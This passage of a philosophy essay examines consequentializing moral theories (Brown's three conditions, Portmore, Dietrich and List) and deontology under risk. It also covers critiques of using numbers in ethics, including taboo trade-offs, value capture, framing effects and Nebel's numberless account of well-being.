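| Give the aspirin away | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Take both tablets | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Give the tablets away | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Theodore Sider's self/other utilitarianism uses the first two columns of numbers. An act is wrong only if some alternative is better both in total and for people other than the agent. Taking the aspirin is best in total and giving it away is best for others, so both are permissible. But giving the tablets away is better than keeping them on both rankings, so keeping them is wrong.

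Portmore avoids this by using the last two columns instead. You may then keep the aspirin or give it away, and the same is true of the tablets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the multiplier of ten seems arbitrary. It would let you keep tablets that would relieve nine strangers of pain as bad as yours, but not tablets that would relieve eleven.

These dual rankings work much like the sets of utility functions for careers that a person can't compare, but they are more lenient because an option is wrong only if an alternative beats it on both rankings. If there is no stranger, you may throw the aspirin away and keep your headache, since nobody else is worse off. This is probably the right verdict for a moral theory, though not for a theory of what is good for you.

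### Brown's three conditions

Brown asks which sets of verdicts a single ranking can produce. He treats outcomes as possible worlds and assumes that each act would lead to exactly one of them. A theory's verdicts are the worlds it permits each agent to choose from any finite set. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one ordering of worlds on which the permitted worlds in every choice are those at least as good as all the others. This definition is broad because agents don't have to aim at the best outcome, and the ranking doesn't have to explain why acts are right.

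Brown proves that a theory satisfies the definition if and only if it meets three conditions.

- Agent neutrality: if two agents face the same worlds, the same worlds are permissible for both.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one of the available worlds is always permissible.
- Dominance: if x is permissible and y is wrong in some choice, then y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

An ordering guarantees all three. To prove the converse, we construct the ordering from choices between two worlds, counting A as at least as good as B if A is permissible when B is the only alternative. At least one of the two is always permissible, so the ordering is complete.

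Suppose the ordering were not transitive. Then A would be permissible against B, and B against C, but A would be wrong against C. C would have to be permissible against A, so by dominance A would also be wrong in a choice among all three. B would have to be wrong in that choice too, because otherwise dominance would make A wrong against B, which it isn't. C would also have to be wrong, because otherwise dominance would make B wrong against C. All three would then be wrong, which is a moral dilemma. A similar argument shows that the ordering gives the right verdicts in larger choices.

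The theorem guarantees an ordering but not a utility function. For example, a theory that ranks outcomes by exact length of life, and uses exact sums of money only to break ties, can meet Brown's three conditions and still have no utility function.

Familiar moral views violate each condition. Suppose Abe and Bert must each choose between the same two worlds. In one, only Abe breaks a promise, and in the other, only Bert does. If each must keep his own promise, they must choose differently, which violates agent neutrality. A duty to care for one's own children violates it in the same way.

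Absolute duties can violate the second condition. Someone may have promised to attend two weddings that take place at the same time in different cities. If breaking a promise is always wrong, every option is wrong.

Theories that require only a good enough outcome violate dominance. In Brown's example, a world is permissible if its total wellbeing is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative.

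| World | Total wellbeing | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 100 | Permissible | Permissible |
| X | 80 | Wrong | Permissible |
| Y | 120 | Permissible | Not available |
| Z | 60 | Not available | Wrong |

In the first choice, W is permissible and X is wrong because its total is below 96, which is 0.8 times Y's total. Dominance then requires X to be wrong whenever W is available, but X is permissible in the second choice. Self/other utilitarianism also violates dominance, as do the common verdicts about the collapsing building: when you can save both children, it is wrong to save only one but permissible to do nothing.

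### Which failures can a relative ranking repair?

Giving Abe and Bert separate rankings reproduces the verdicts about their promises. Brown objects that there is then no one thing that everybody ought to maximise. A defender could say that Abe and Bert do maximise the same thing, each in his own way, just as two runners both aim to win the race. A single ranking could then cover pairs of a world and a person, such as "this world, for Abe" and "that world, for Bert". But nobody has to choose between a world for Abe and a world for Bert. We could put all of Abe's pairs above or below all of Bert's without changing any verdict, so the ranking is never unique.

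This is a good objection to the claim that everyone ought to promote a single thing, the good. It matters much less to someone who only wants to represent the theory's verdicts, because a utility function also involves arbitrary choices, such as where to put its zero.

Brown acknowledges that agent neutrality would rule nothing out if no two people could ever face the same worlds, because different people's rankings could then never conflict and we could combine them into one. According to Dietrich and List's *What Matters and How it Matters* (2017), Oddie and Milne defended agent-neutral versions of consequentializing in 1991. But if Abe's ranking became part of everyone's, the bystander would also have to think it better for two people to break their promises than for Abe to break his. That is harder to believe than the claim that Abe himself should prefer it.

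Making the ranking relative to the menu removes violations of dominance, since dominance compares different menus. However, it also lets us represent someone who takes an apple only when the number of apples is odd, unless we limit which differences count. A partial ordering is a less drastic way to fix the ranking for the theory about good enough outcomes. We count one world as worse than another only if it has less than 0.8 times as much wellbeing, and permit any world that isn't worse than another available world. This makes X wrong in the first choice and permissible in the second. But it leaves W and X unranked, while a supporter of the theory presumably thinks W is better and only denies that we must choose it.

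Relative rankings do not help with the two weddings, because any ordering of finitely many options has at least one option at the top, whoever does the ranking. Martin Peterson suggested a circular ranking, in which every option is worse than some alternative. But no utility function can represent such a ranking, and it needs at least three options, since with only two weddings each would have to be better than the other.

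We could instead leave the weddings unranked and permit only options at least as good as every alternative. Brown replies that an option is one of the best if no alternative is better, so a consequentialist must permit it. Suppose Salisbury Cathedral and Stonehenge are incomparable and nothing in Britain is more impressive than either. A guide who promised to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain would keep that promise by taking you to the cathedral.

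Dreier replies that theories with moral dilemmas are implausible. Brown also doubts that there are any dilemmas, but takes the conflict as evidence that consequentialism has real content. Either way, a ranking cannot represent the view of someone who thinks they would act wrongly whichever wedding they chose.

### Same verdicts, different reasons

Two theories can agree about which acts are right but disagree about why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a utilitarian with a believer who thinks that God wants us to maximise happiness and that acts are right because God wills them. The two reach the same verdicts. But if the believer became convinced that God wants us to torture children for fun, they would have to conclude this was right, and the utilitarian would not.

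Consequentializing also works in reverse. One can turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by claiming that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximises happiness. So the fact that we can recast a theory of duties as consequentialism is not evidence for consequentialism.

Dreier argued in 2011 that moral theories with the same verdicts differ only in notation, as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit do. He suspects that our idea of a good outcome is not separate from our idea of what to choose. S. Andrew Schroeder replies that the two ideas are separate for many deontologists, who believe that duties can forbid us to bring about the best outcome. They think that an act's good results count in its favour, but that duties limit how we may pursue them.

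Suppose a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. A deontologist may think this wrong even though it has a better outcome than any permissible alternative. In a single ranking, the secret vaccination will be at best just below the permissible acts, alongside giving slightly too little to charity. Yet the two acts seem wrong in very different ways, and may call for different kinds of blame or forgiveness. Separate rankings for goodness and duties would preserve this difference, but only if we don't combine them.

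Frank Jackson gives an example in which people agree about the ranking of outcomes but disagree about what to do. Wonderful things will happen if you raise both arms, and dreadful things if you raise only the left. If you raise neither arm, or only the right, the outcome will be acceptable. You could raise both, but if you raise your left arm, you will not in fact raise your right. Some philosophers conclude that you ought not to raise your left arm, because the result would be dreadful, while others conclude that you ought to, because raising it is part of the best thing you could do. A ranking of outcomes doesn't settle this, so even a consequentialist needs a further principle about which acts to compare.

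### Objections to the recast theories, and Portmore's replies

Unlike Dreier, Portmore wants a theory that is more attractive than either utilitarianism or the usual theories of duty, because it combines consequentialism with plausible verdicts. S. Andrew Schroeder points out that the two projects are incompatible, since a recast theory that only restates the original can't be more attractive than it.

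Nozick and others regard theories recast as rankings of outcomes as gimmicks. One can produce them mechanically by ranking the outcome of every permissible act above the outcome of every wrong one. This method explains nothing, just like assigning 1 to whatever an agent wants to do and 0 to everything else. Portmore answers that we can judge what people ought to prefer without first deciding what they ought to do. Suppose a stranger can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people, and your child is in the smaller group. You may think that the stranger ought to save the larger group, but that you ought to prefer him to save your child's.

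In Abe's case, Portmore appeals to people's special responsibility for their own actions. Abe would deserve more blame for breaking his own promise than for letting two other people break theirs, so he has reason to prefer keeping it. This is a good answer to the charge of gimmickry, but it no longer guarantees that the ranking will match the original theory. If a theory requires you to turn your daughter in to the police, and you ought to prefer that she go free, Portmore has to give up one of these judgements.

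Another objection is that recast theories change the meaning of "good". Many people find the idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome attractive. Mark Schroeder argues that this attraction does not carry over to outcomes that are "best relative to Abe", because philosophers invented that notion and it has no clear connection with ordinary goodness. Brown allows consequentialists to define "the good" as whatever we ought to maximise, if anything. Consequentialism could still be false on this definition because there may be nothing we ought to maximise, just as there was no phlogiston for burning things to release. But the definition cannot explain why maximising the good seemed attractive.

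Portmore therefore talks about reasons for preference instead of goodness. On his view, it is always permissible to bring about the outcome that you ought to prefer to every alternative. This idea is easy to understand without a special notion of goodness, since parents may prefer their own children's safety to that of other children without claiming that it is better for the world. Benjamin Sachs objects that a deontologist can accept the same idea by agreeing that Abe ought to prefer keeping his promise. To make the view distinctively consequentialist, Portmore adds that acts are right or wrong *because of* the agent's reasons for preferring their outcomes.

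One objection to that addition is that he has the reasons backwards. W. D. Ross thought that if breaking promises is bad, it is bad because it is wrong. Christopher Howard makes a similar point about a case where the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. If killing is wrong because you ought to prefer an outcome in which you don't kill, the explanation seems to be about your own innocence, when it ought to be about the person you would kill.

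Portmore replies that the victim can still come first in the explanation. You must not treat people as mere means, so you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't, and therefore killing the sixth stranger is wrong. This explanation is consistent, but it is hard to see why it needs the step about preference. If the victim's status gives you a reason to prefer not to kill, it seems that it could directly give you a reason not to kill. Portmore's answer is that every intentional action aims at making the world go a certain way, so reasons for acting come from reasons for wanting the world to go that way. Paul Hurley and others reject this account of action. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who is more sure that killing the stranger is wrong than that all reasons for action work as Portmore thinks.

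### Representing what matters

Dietrich and List avoid these difficulties by including a theory's reasons in its representation. Their representation specifies which properties matter in each situation and which sets of properties outweigh which others. An option is permissible if its relevant properties outweigh or match those of every alternative.

Some properties of an option don't depend on the alternatives, such as a dish being vegetarian. Others depend on the situation, such as being the dish with the most calories on the menu. Dietrich and List call a theory consequentialist if only properties of the first kind ever matter. For a utilitarian, the property that matters is total wellbeing. In a theory that permits any good enough outcome, what matters is whether an option has at least 0.8 times as much wellbeing as every alternative, which depends on what the alternatives are. We can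 represent the two weddings by stipulating that a set of properties that includes a broken promise neither outweighs nor matches any set, even itself, so both options are wrong.

The approach can also be used to find an ordering that underlies verdicts that form a cycle. Dietrich and List's example, which they take from Alex Voorhoeve, resembles the spectrum from torture to dust specks.

| Option | Total welfare |
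|---|---|
| Cure one young person of a terminal illness | 5,000 |
| Save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment | 10,000 |
| Save several billion people from a very slight impairment | 15,000 |

Many people would choose the second option over the first and the third over the second, since each does more good than the one before. But they would choose the first over the third, because it seems disrespectful to let someone die to spare others a trivial harm. Dietrich and List treat disrespectfulness as a relevant property that the third option has only when the first is available. Any set of properties that includes disrespectfulness ranks below every set that doesn't, and otherwise sets with more welfare rank higher. This is an ordering, although it ranks sets of properties rather than options. It also implies that we should choose the second option if all three are available.

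The verdicts still don't determine the reasons. Suppose everyone ought to pursue their own welfare. We could say that Ann's welfare matters when Ann chooses and Bob's when Bob chooses, or that one property, the chooser's own welfare, always matters. Both descriptions give the same verdicts. And if "being this option on this menu" counts as a relevant property, we can represent any verdicts. Dietrich and List therefore need a limit on which properties can count as relevant, much as Broome needs a limit on how finely we describe outcomes. The advantage of their approach is that it correctly treats the disagreement as being about what matters.

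### What duties need before expected value applies

In the cases so far, everyone has known what would happen. A ranking that matches a theory's verdicts under certainty is only ordinal, so its numbers can't tell us which risks to take. Suppose Abe has promised to visit a friend in hospital. The best outcome is that he has lunch with his sister and still arrives in time, the second best is that he skips lunch and makes the visit, and the worst is that he has lunch and misses the visit. If we assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, the verdicts under certainty allow any number between 0 and 1 for the second best.

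| Value of visiting without lunch | Highest permissible risk of missing the visit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% |

To choose among these numbers, a deontologist has to judge how large a risk of breaking a promise would be acceptable for the sake of lunch, because many different numbers are consistent with the promise mattering more. These judgements must also form a ranking of gambles that satisfies the expected utility axioms. A duty to give people fair chances may prevent this, as in Diamond's coin toss, unless fairness is counted as part of the outcomes.

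Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, conclude that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of non-consequentialist theories, though some versions fit less easily. They ask how a deontologist would rank an act that is equally likely to fulfil an obligation or to be morally neutral. They also ask whether duties depend on the agent and the time. The answer determines whether a person should treat a risk to his own later promises, or to another person's promises, the same way as a risk to a current one of his own.

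Peterson also asks whether we should judge acts by the duties they actually fulfil or by those we could expect them to fulfil. Suppose Abe takes a 60% risk of missing the visit but arrives in time. He has done nothing wrong on the first view, but on the second he has acted wrongly if the risk was too high. The choice between actual and expected results also arises outside theories of duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, critics have accused both consequentialists and deontologists of having no plausible way to deal with uncertainty.

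S. Andrew Schroeder thinks that some deontologists should refuse to answer the question about mixed acts. A Kantian may judge the principle on which someone acts, not the results. Abe either acts on a permissible principle or he doesn't, so no act has a 50% chance of fulfilling his obligation. This avoids assigning a value to the gamble, but it doesn't tell Abe whether to have lunch. A principle such as "keep your promises unless the risk of failing is small" must still specify which risks are small, and "try to keep your promises" must specify how hard to try.

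Numbers can provide such an account without giving the reason for the duty. Colyvan, Cox and Steele admit that their models misrepresent or obscure a deontologist's reasons. Abe could use the table to decide that a 5% risk of missing the visit is acceptable and a 20% risk is not, and still believe that he owes his friend the visit because he promised, not because of where the outcome ranks.

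## Whether the language of numbers distorts moral judgement

Critics of the mathematical approach doubt that people can use numbers as Abe does, to weigh a risk without losing sight of why it matters. Some complain that using numbers implies more precision than our judgements have. Others say that a single scale hides differences between kinds of value, that being willing to compare some things betrays them, or that people who adopt a simple measure forget the richer value it stood for. Representation theorems answer only part of this criticism, because they show which rankings numbers can represent, while much of the criticism is about how using numbers changes the people who use them.

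### False precision

In *Against utility functions*, Qiaochu Yuan warns that people who think they know their own utility function can draw bizarre conclusions about what everyone ought to do and, in serious cases, act on them. When a reader objected that any consistent preferences must have the structure of a utility function, Yuan replied that people take the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem too seriously, because nobody knows probabilities or utilities to arbitrary precision or can work them out in time for most decisions.

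Another reader answered that the theorem doesn't assume any of this. It applies to anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms, including someone who has never done a calculation. Only a person who chooses by consulting an explicit utility function needs to know the numbers. This answer is correct, but it doesn't help someone who is trying to calculate.

In the theorem, a precise utility comes from an exact point of indifference, as the patient's utility of 0.7 for partial recovery did. If a patient hesitates at every chance of full recovery between 60% and 80%, we have no reason to write 0.7 rather than 0.65. We should write down the range instead, which is often enough.

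Suppose a health service can give 100 patients an extra year of good health, or give a larger group an extra year in chronic pain. The people deciding think a year in pain is worth between 0.4 and 0.7 of a healthy year. The table shows how many healthy years the larger group's gain is worth.

| Size of the larger group | If a year in pain is worth 0.4 | If it is worth 0.55 | If it is worth 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
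| 300 patients | 120 | 165 | 210 |
| 200 patients | 80 | 110 | 140 |

With 300 patients, the larger group's gain is worth more than 100 healthy years across the whole range, so a vague judgement settles the choice. With 200 patients, a vague judgement isn't enough, because the gain is worth more than 100 healthy years in only part of the range. Someone who used only the midpoint of 0.55 would favour the larger group both times and wouldn't notice that the second verdict depends on a digit they made up.

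Yuan's other worry is harder to answer. Someone who is wrong about their utility function, perhaps disastrously wrong, may make their preferences consistent with the mistake, while inconsistency can protect them from extremely bad decisions. For example, a person who believes both that happiness is all that matters and that torture is always wrong has inconsistent principles, but the second limits the damage if the first is mistaken. A representation theorem describes consistent preferences, but it doesn't guarantee that making your preferences consistent will improve them.

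### Different kinds of value on one scale

Charles Taylor argued in *The Diversity of Goods* (1982) that some moral distinctions are qualitative. Suppose someone would lose a promotion by speaking up for a colleague whom their employer has treated unfairly. They may see silence as cowardly or base, not just as an option that contains less of what they want. If we score speaking up as 9 and silence as 6, we lose this contrast. Elizabeth Anderson developed a related view in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She thinks we value things in different ways, for example by respecting people, loving friends, admiring works of art and using tools. Using something a great deal doesn't amount to respecting it.

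Part of this complaint rests on a misunderstanding of what the numbers mean. A person who gives two options the same utility is only ranking them equally, not claiming that they contain equal amounts of some common substance. Similarly, a church and a pub can both stand 200 metres above sea level. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, points out that how good something is for you cannot literally be a number, because it could then be greater or less than your height, which makes no sense.

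But Taylor and Anderson could accept all this and still object to deciding from the numbers alone. Suppose two hospitals both rank asking for a patient's consent above saving an hour of staff time. One thinks it owes this to the patient, while the other thinks patients like being asked. When a doctor forgets to ask, the first hospital will apologise and the second may think a voucher is enough. Their rankings could still be identical, so a utility function can't show the difference in attitude. The function should therefore come with the reasons for the ranking, as it does in Dietrich and List's approach.

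### Putting a price on a friendship

Joseph Raz observed in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that many people would leave their spouse for a month to take a well-paid job, but would be indignant if someone offered them the same money simply to stay away. He concluded that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it is to be a spouse or friend. On his view, someone who is willing to price a friendship is incapable of having friends, even though they have not made a mistake about the friendship's value.

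Ruth Chang replied that a good friend can also refuse the money because friendship is worth more, which is a comparison. Raz's example suggests that comparison alone is not the problem, since the person who takes the job also gives up a month with their spouse for money. The two exchanges seem to differ in meaning. Taking the job is a sacrifice for a career, while taking the other offer treats the spouse's company as something for sale.

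According to Fiske and Tetlock's *Taboo Trade-offs*, people asked to put a monetary value on their children, their loyalty to their country or acts of friendship find the questions morally offensive, not merely confusing. *What's bad is easy*, a paper on taboo values and emotion, notes that taboo trade-offs typically involve an unfamiliar measure, such as dollars for freedom. Unfamiliarity could explain why people have no answer ready, but not why the question angers them.

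*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports five experiments on thoughts that people regard as forbidden. It defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendental significance, which rules out comparisons and trade-offs (quoted in the blog post *Tetlock the Prophet*). In the first two experiments, people responded to trade-offs between sacred values and money with moral outrage and "cleansing", which means reaffirming the value to distance themselves from the violation.

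In one of these experiments, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. They condemned him if he chose the other needs. They also thought less of him if he saved the boy after long deliberation than if he did so at once. When he instead had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him for taking his time.

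These reactions fit Raz's view that considering a price can be wrong in itself, but deliberation is also evidence of what a person cares about. Clayton Critcher, Yoel Inbar and David Pizarro tested this in 2013 with stories about people who found a wallet full of cash. Participants thought better of someone who handed it in quickly than of someone who hesitated first, and worse of someone who quickly kept it. A quick decision suggests that the person wasn't tempted by the alternative. The people who judged the slow administrator may likewise have thought worse of him because he seemed tempted by the money, without believing that lives and money are incomparable.

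The outrage also depends on how someone describes the trade-off. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a trade-off between sacred and secular values when it is presented as routine or tragic. The values may never have been as absolute as people claimed, or people may object to the motive rather than the comparison, since the hospital's $1 million could buy equipment that saves other children. Economists argue that scarcity makes such trade-offs unavoidable, and an administrator who refuses to think about them will still make them.

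Opposition to a market is just as hard to interpret. The blog post *Tetlock and Taboo* describes a survey in which 90% of people opposed markets for organs and adoption. Someone may oppose paying for kidneys because they think putting a price on the body demeans it, or because they expect poor people to sell kidneys out of desperation. Only the first reason is an objection to pricing itself, since the second could be part of an ordinary calculation of consequences.

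The most important evidence comes from experiments that Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues reported in 2007. The participants were about 600 Israeli settlers, over 500 Palestinian refugees and about 700 Palestinian students, all people with a great deal at stake. Each judged one of several hypothetical peace deals. The basic deal required their side to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right to return. A second version added a material benefit, which for the settlers was $1 billion a year in American aid to Israel for a hundred years. In a third version, the other side also gave up something sacred.

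Among people who thought that no benefit could justify the concession, adding money to the deal increased anger and support for violence, while adding a symbolic concession from the other side reduced both. In a later study of attitudes to Iran's nuclear programme, Morteza Dehghani and colleagues found a similar backlash among the minority of Iranians who treated the programme as sacred. These are judgements about hypothetical deals, so they don't show what people would do if a government made the offer. But they are a good reason not to assume that adding money always makes a deal more attractive.

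A utility function can represent these preferences. "We gave up the land for peace" and "we sold the land" are different outcomes, and the function can give the second a lower number. It can also represent the preferences of a friend who would refuse any sum, and an economist could work these out without asking the friend to name a price. But we can't use a representation theorem to answer Raz's claim that a good friend wouldn't rank the options at all. We could include "having considered the offer" in the outcome and rank that low, but the friend would then have to consider the offer to find out that they shouldn't.

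### When a measure replaces the value

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a relative's long holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits to count their steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goals. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but steps were the only one of the three with a score.

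Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, happens when a person or group takes on a value from outside without adapting it to their own situation, and it comes to dominate their decisions. Using a measure doesn't have to lead to this. Someone who wants to feel less stiff after years at a desk may aim for a number of steps, then ask after a few months whether they feel better, and drop the target if they don't. They use the step count as a proxy and still judge it by their own idea of health. A person can also be captured without changing how they describe their values. An academic may say that they care about truth and understanding, but judge every article by its citations.

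Nguyen's main example comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Students used to choose a school by reading about its mission, talking to people and visiting. Schools had different aims, such as legal research, corporate work or serving poor communities. After the magazine *US News and World Report* began to publish a ranking, the ranking came to dominate prospective students' online discussions. Schools that pursued an unusual mission fell in the ranking and lost donations and applicants, so most gave up their missions.

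Nguyen acknowledges that the schools may only have been responding to incentives. Students also had a practical reason to care about the ranking, because employers did. He reports that most students nevertheless seemed to care about the ranking for its own sake, but it is difficult to tell people's motives from what they write on a forum. The United Nations' Human Development Index is a clearer case, because no concrete reward depended on a country's position. Its designers published it with a long report explaining that a single ranking of countries by quality of life was a gross oversimplification, but governments largely ignored the report and tried to raise their positions.

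Nguyen thinks that better measures would not solve the problem, because the features that make a measure useful to a large institution also make it a poor personal value. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a dry region. This was a good measure of what land was worth to the people living on it, but only someone with local knowledge could apply it. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can record acres and add them up. Institutions need measures like the acre, which ignore local differences and nobody can adjust.

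People need to adjust their personal values. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to progress up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He enjoyed climbing again after he began to look for elegant climbs and do them with as much control as he could. Someone who treated the scale as the whole point of climbing would have had no reason to make this change.

People also trust numbers more than they should. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a claim if it is easy to process, for instance because it is familiar or printed in a clearer font. Nguyen suggests that the same effect makes numbers more believable, because everyone is used to them. This is plausible, though the experiments on fonts don't test it directly.

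Many people buy a Fitbit because they want the score to motivate them, and Nguyen accepts that the benefit may outweigh the harm. He also isn't arguing against utility functions. A utility function for the two friends before their holiday would have covered opera, dinners and health, so a step count could not have replaced it. But representation theorems don't rule out value capture, because they start from whatever ranking a person has. Someone who always chooses the option with the most expected steps satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Before buying the device, they may have had no settled view about how much exercise an evening at the opera was worth, so part of what went wrong was that their preferences became more coherent.

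### Does doing sums make people selfish?

If calculation itself makes people less moral, even a perfect utility function could harm the person who uses it. Long Wang, Chen-Bo Zhong and Keith Murnighan tested this in *The Social and Ethical Consequences of a Calculative Mindset* (2014). In a series of experiments, some participants did calculation tasks and others did comparable tasks without calculation. They then played games in which they could share money with a stranger or lie to gain more. Those who had calculated kept more for themselves and lied more often.

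The result is striking because the calculations had nothing to do with the games. But psychologists' findings about such small influences have often failed to replicate. An earlier study had found that seeing a picture of money made people more favourable to the existing social system. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated that study in 36 samples and found no effect. Wang and colleagues used a different task and measured a different outcome, so this doesn't refute their result, but it is a reason to wait for large independent replications.

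Their experiments also don't show whether the effect persists when the calculation is about other people's welfare, which is the most relevant question. A charity that calculates how many people a vaccine will save is using numbers to think about those people's interests, but someone who does a page of arithmetic and then divides $10 with a stranger isn't using numbers to think about the stranger's. Without evidence that the effect persists in calculations like the charity's, the experiments don't count against its method.

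### Two thousand birds and two hundred thousand

Defenders of calculation argue that moral judgement without numbers also has serious faults. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much their household would pay to cover waste-oil ponds with nets so that migrating birds would not drown. Each group heard a different estimate of how many birds the nets would save.

| Birds saved | Average payment | Payment per bird |
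|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

People offered only 10% more money to save a hundred times as many birds. Limited budgets can't explain this, because a household that would pay $88 for 200,000 birds could have offered much less for 2,000. If the reason were that each additional bird matters less than the one before, as in the example of the headaches, the first 2,000 birds would account for about nine tenths of the value of saving 200,000, which hardly anyone would believe. Daniel Kahneman and others suggested that people were picturing a single bird soaked in oil and offering an amount that expressed how they felt about it.

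The study has important weaknesses. Exxon funded it after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, when the company had an interest in discrediting surveys that put a value on environmental damage. The researchers recruited people in shopping malls. They also told participants that the deaths would amount to much less than 1%, less than 1%, or about 2% of the bird population. These percentages are all small, so people who paid attention to them had little reason to give different answers. The economist Richard Carson reviewed the wider literature in 1997 and found that most surveys detected some sensitivity to scale. But his review doesn't show that intuition handles scale well, because people can offer more for a larger benefit and still increase their offer by far too little.

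The bird study is also a problem for people who want to put a price on everything. If the answers mostly express a feeling, then $80 does not measure what 2,000 birds are worth, and neither does $80 multiplied by the number of households. The study supports counting the birds but not relying on the dollar figures.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who chose the torture over the dust specks, argues in *Circular Altruism* (2008) that refusing to calculate leads to avoidable deaths, and he advises readers to "shut up and multiply". Suppose you can save 400 people for certain, or take a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. He says that most people choose the certain option, although the gamble saves 450 people on average. Describing the same options as 100 certain deaths or a 10% chance of 500 deaths makes the gamble sound better.

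There is good evidence for this kind of reversal. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of 152 people, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 people read the same options described in terms of deaths, and 78% of them chose the gamble. The Many Labs project reproduced this effect, though it failed to reproduce the effect of money.

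Arithmetic shows that the two descriptions are of the same options, so something has gone wrong when people's answers change, whatever their view of risk. It doesn't follow that the gamble in Yudkowsky's example is right. On Buchak's theory, for instance, a person may give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome. But this caution loses many lives if the choice comes up often. If a government faces a hundred independent emergencies of this kind, always taking the certain option saves 40,000 people, while always gambling saves about 45,000. The gambles have a more than 99% chance of saving more people overall.

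Multiplication can also lead people badly astray, as commenters on *Against utility functions* point out. One complains that followers of Yudkowsky's advice refuse to give their money to a stranger who promises them vast utilities in return, and that nobody has explained when it is rational to ignore a calculation. Another replies by imagining 300 decisions, in 100 of which you followed your calculations against your intuitions and regretted it once. This commenter argues that it would be foolish to give up calculating because of one failure, just as engineers still use Newton's mechanics although it fails at very high speeds. This is sensible, but engineers know roughly where Newton's mechanics fails, and no one has a comparable record for moral calculations. Regret would also be a biased measure of failure, because someone who has adopted the wrong values may not regret the result.

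### Moral claims without numbers

Counting birds or lives is different from assigning a number to how well a life goes. Nebel replaces numbers of the latter kind, utilities, with the amounts of well-being they are supposed to represent. He then asks what we must be able to say about those amounts for a moral claim to make sense.

| Moral claim | What we must be able to compare |
|---|---|
| The policy is better for everyone | Outcomes for the same person |
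| The policy helps the worst-off person | How well off different people are |
| Ann gains more than Bob loses | The sizes of different people's gains and losses |
| Ann is twice as well off as Bob | Amounts of well-being, including combinations of them |

None of these claims requires a utility function. Even a utilitarian can weigh gains against losses without one. Suppose a policy benefits Ann but harms Bob and Carl. Bob's health falls from good to fair, and Carl's loss is as large as the difference between fair and poor health, so their combined loss is as large as the difference between good and poor health. If Ann's gain is larger than that, a utilitarian will support the policy.

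Adding numbers is only one way to represent the combination of two amounts of well-being. If the amounts are numbered 1 and 2, their combination can be numbered 3, the sum. We could also relabel every amount by raising 2 to the power of its number. The two amounts are then numbered 2 and 4, and their combination is numbered 8, the product of 2 and 4. A utilitarian who multiplies the new numbers ranks populations exactly as one who adds the old numbers. Nebel concludes that utilitarianism is a view about combining well-being, not about arithmetic with numbers that we could have chosen differently.

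This weakens the charge that numbers make utilitarianism possible by disguising what it does. It doesn't help against Taylor or Raz, however, because they object to comparison itself and could do so even if nobody had invented utility functions. A person who compares Ann's gain with Bob's and Carl's losses in words has still put them on one scale, and a person can rank a friendship against a salary without using numbers.

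Nebel does find places where numbers have misled theorists. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn any set of individual rankings into an overall ranking. He proved that no such rule can respect unanimous preferences, compare two options using only people's rankings of those two, and also avoid letting one person's ranking always decide. Amartya Sen influentially argued that individual rankings contain too little information, and that we also need to compare different people's well-being.

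Theorists require a rule's verdicts to stay the same whenever we replace the utilities with others that represent the same facts, so that the rule can't use information the utilities don't contain. If the utilities represent only each person's ranking, any order-preserving relabelling of anyone's utilities must leave the verdict unchanged, and Arrow's problem returns. Nebel objects that this requirement treats a change in people's welfare like a change in the unit of measurement. Doubling all the numbers may mean that everyone is twice as well off, which might affect our moral judgements, or that we have halved the unit, which shouldn't.

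Prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, shows why this matters. One version assigns a person with well-being w a penalty of e^(−w/λ), where λ is a fixed amount of well-being and e is about 2.718. The penalty falls more and more slowly as a person becomes better off, and the best outcome is the one with the lowest average penalty. Suppose that λ is 10 units.

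| Outcome | Well-being | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Everyone has 10 | 0.368 |
| Unequal | Half have 5, half have 20 | 0.371 |
| Equal, halved | Everyone has 5 | 0.607 |
| Unequal, halved | Half have 2.5, half have 10 | 0.573 |

Equality is slightly better in the first pair and worse in the second. The standard requirement rules this theory out, because the numbers in the second pair are half those in the first. But if we only doubled the size of the unit, λ would also fall from 10 to 5, and the penalties would stay the same. The ranking changes only if people really are half as well off. Nebel compares λ to the half-life of a radioactive substance, which we can state in hours or minutes without changing how fast the substance decays.

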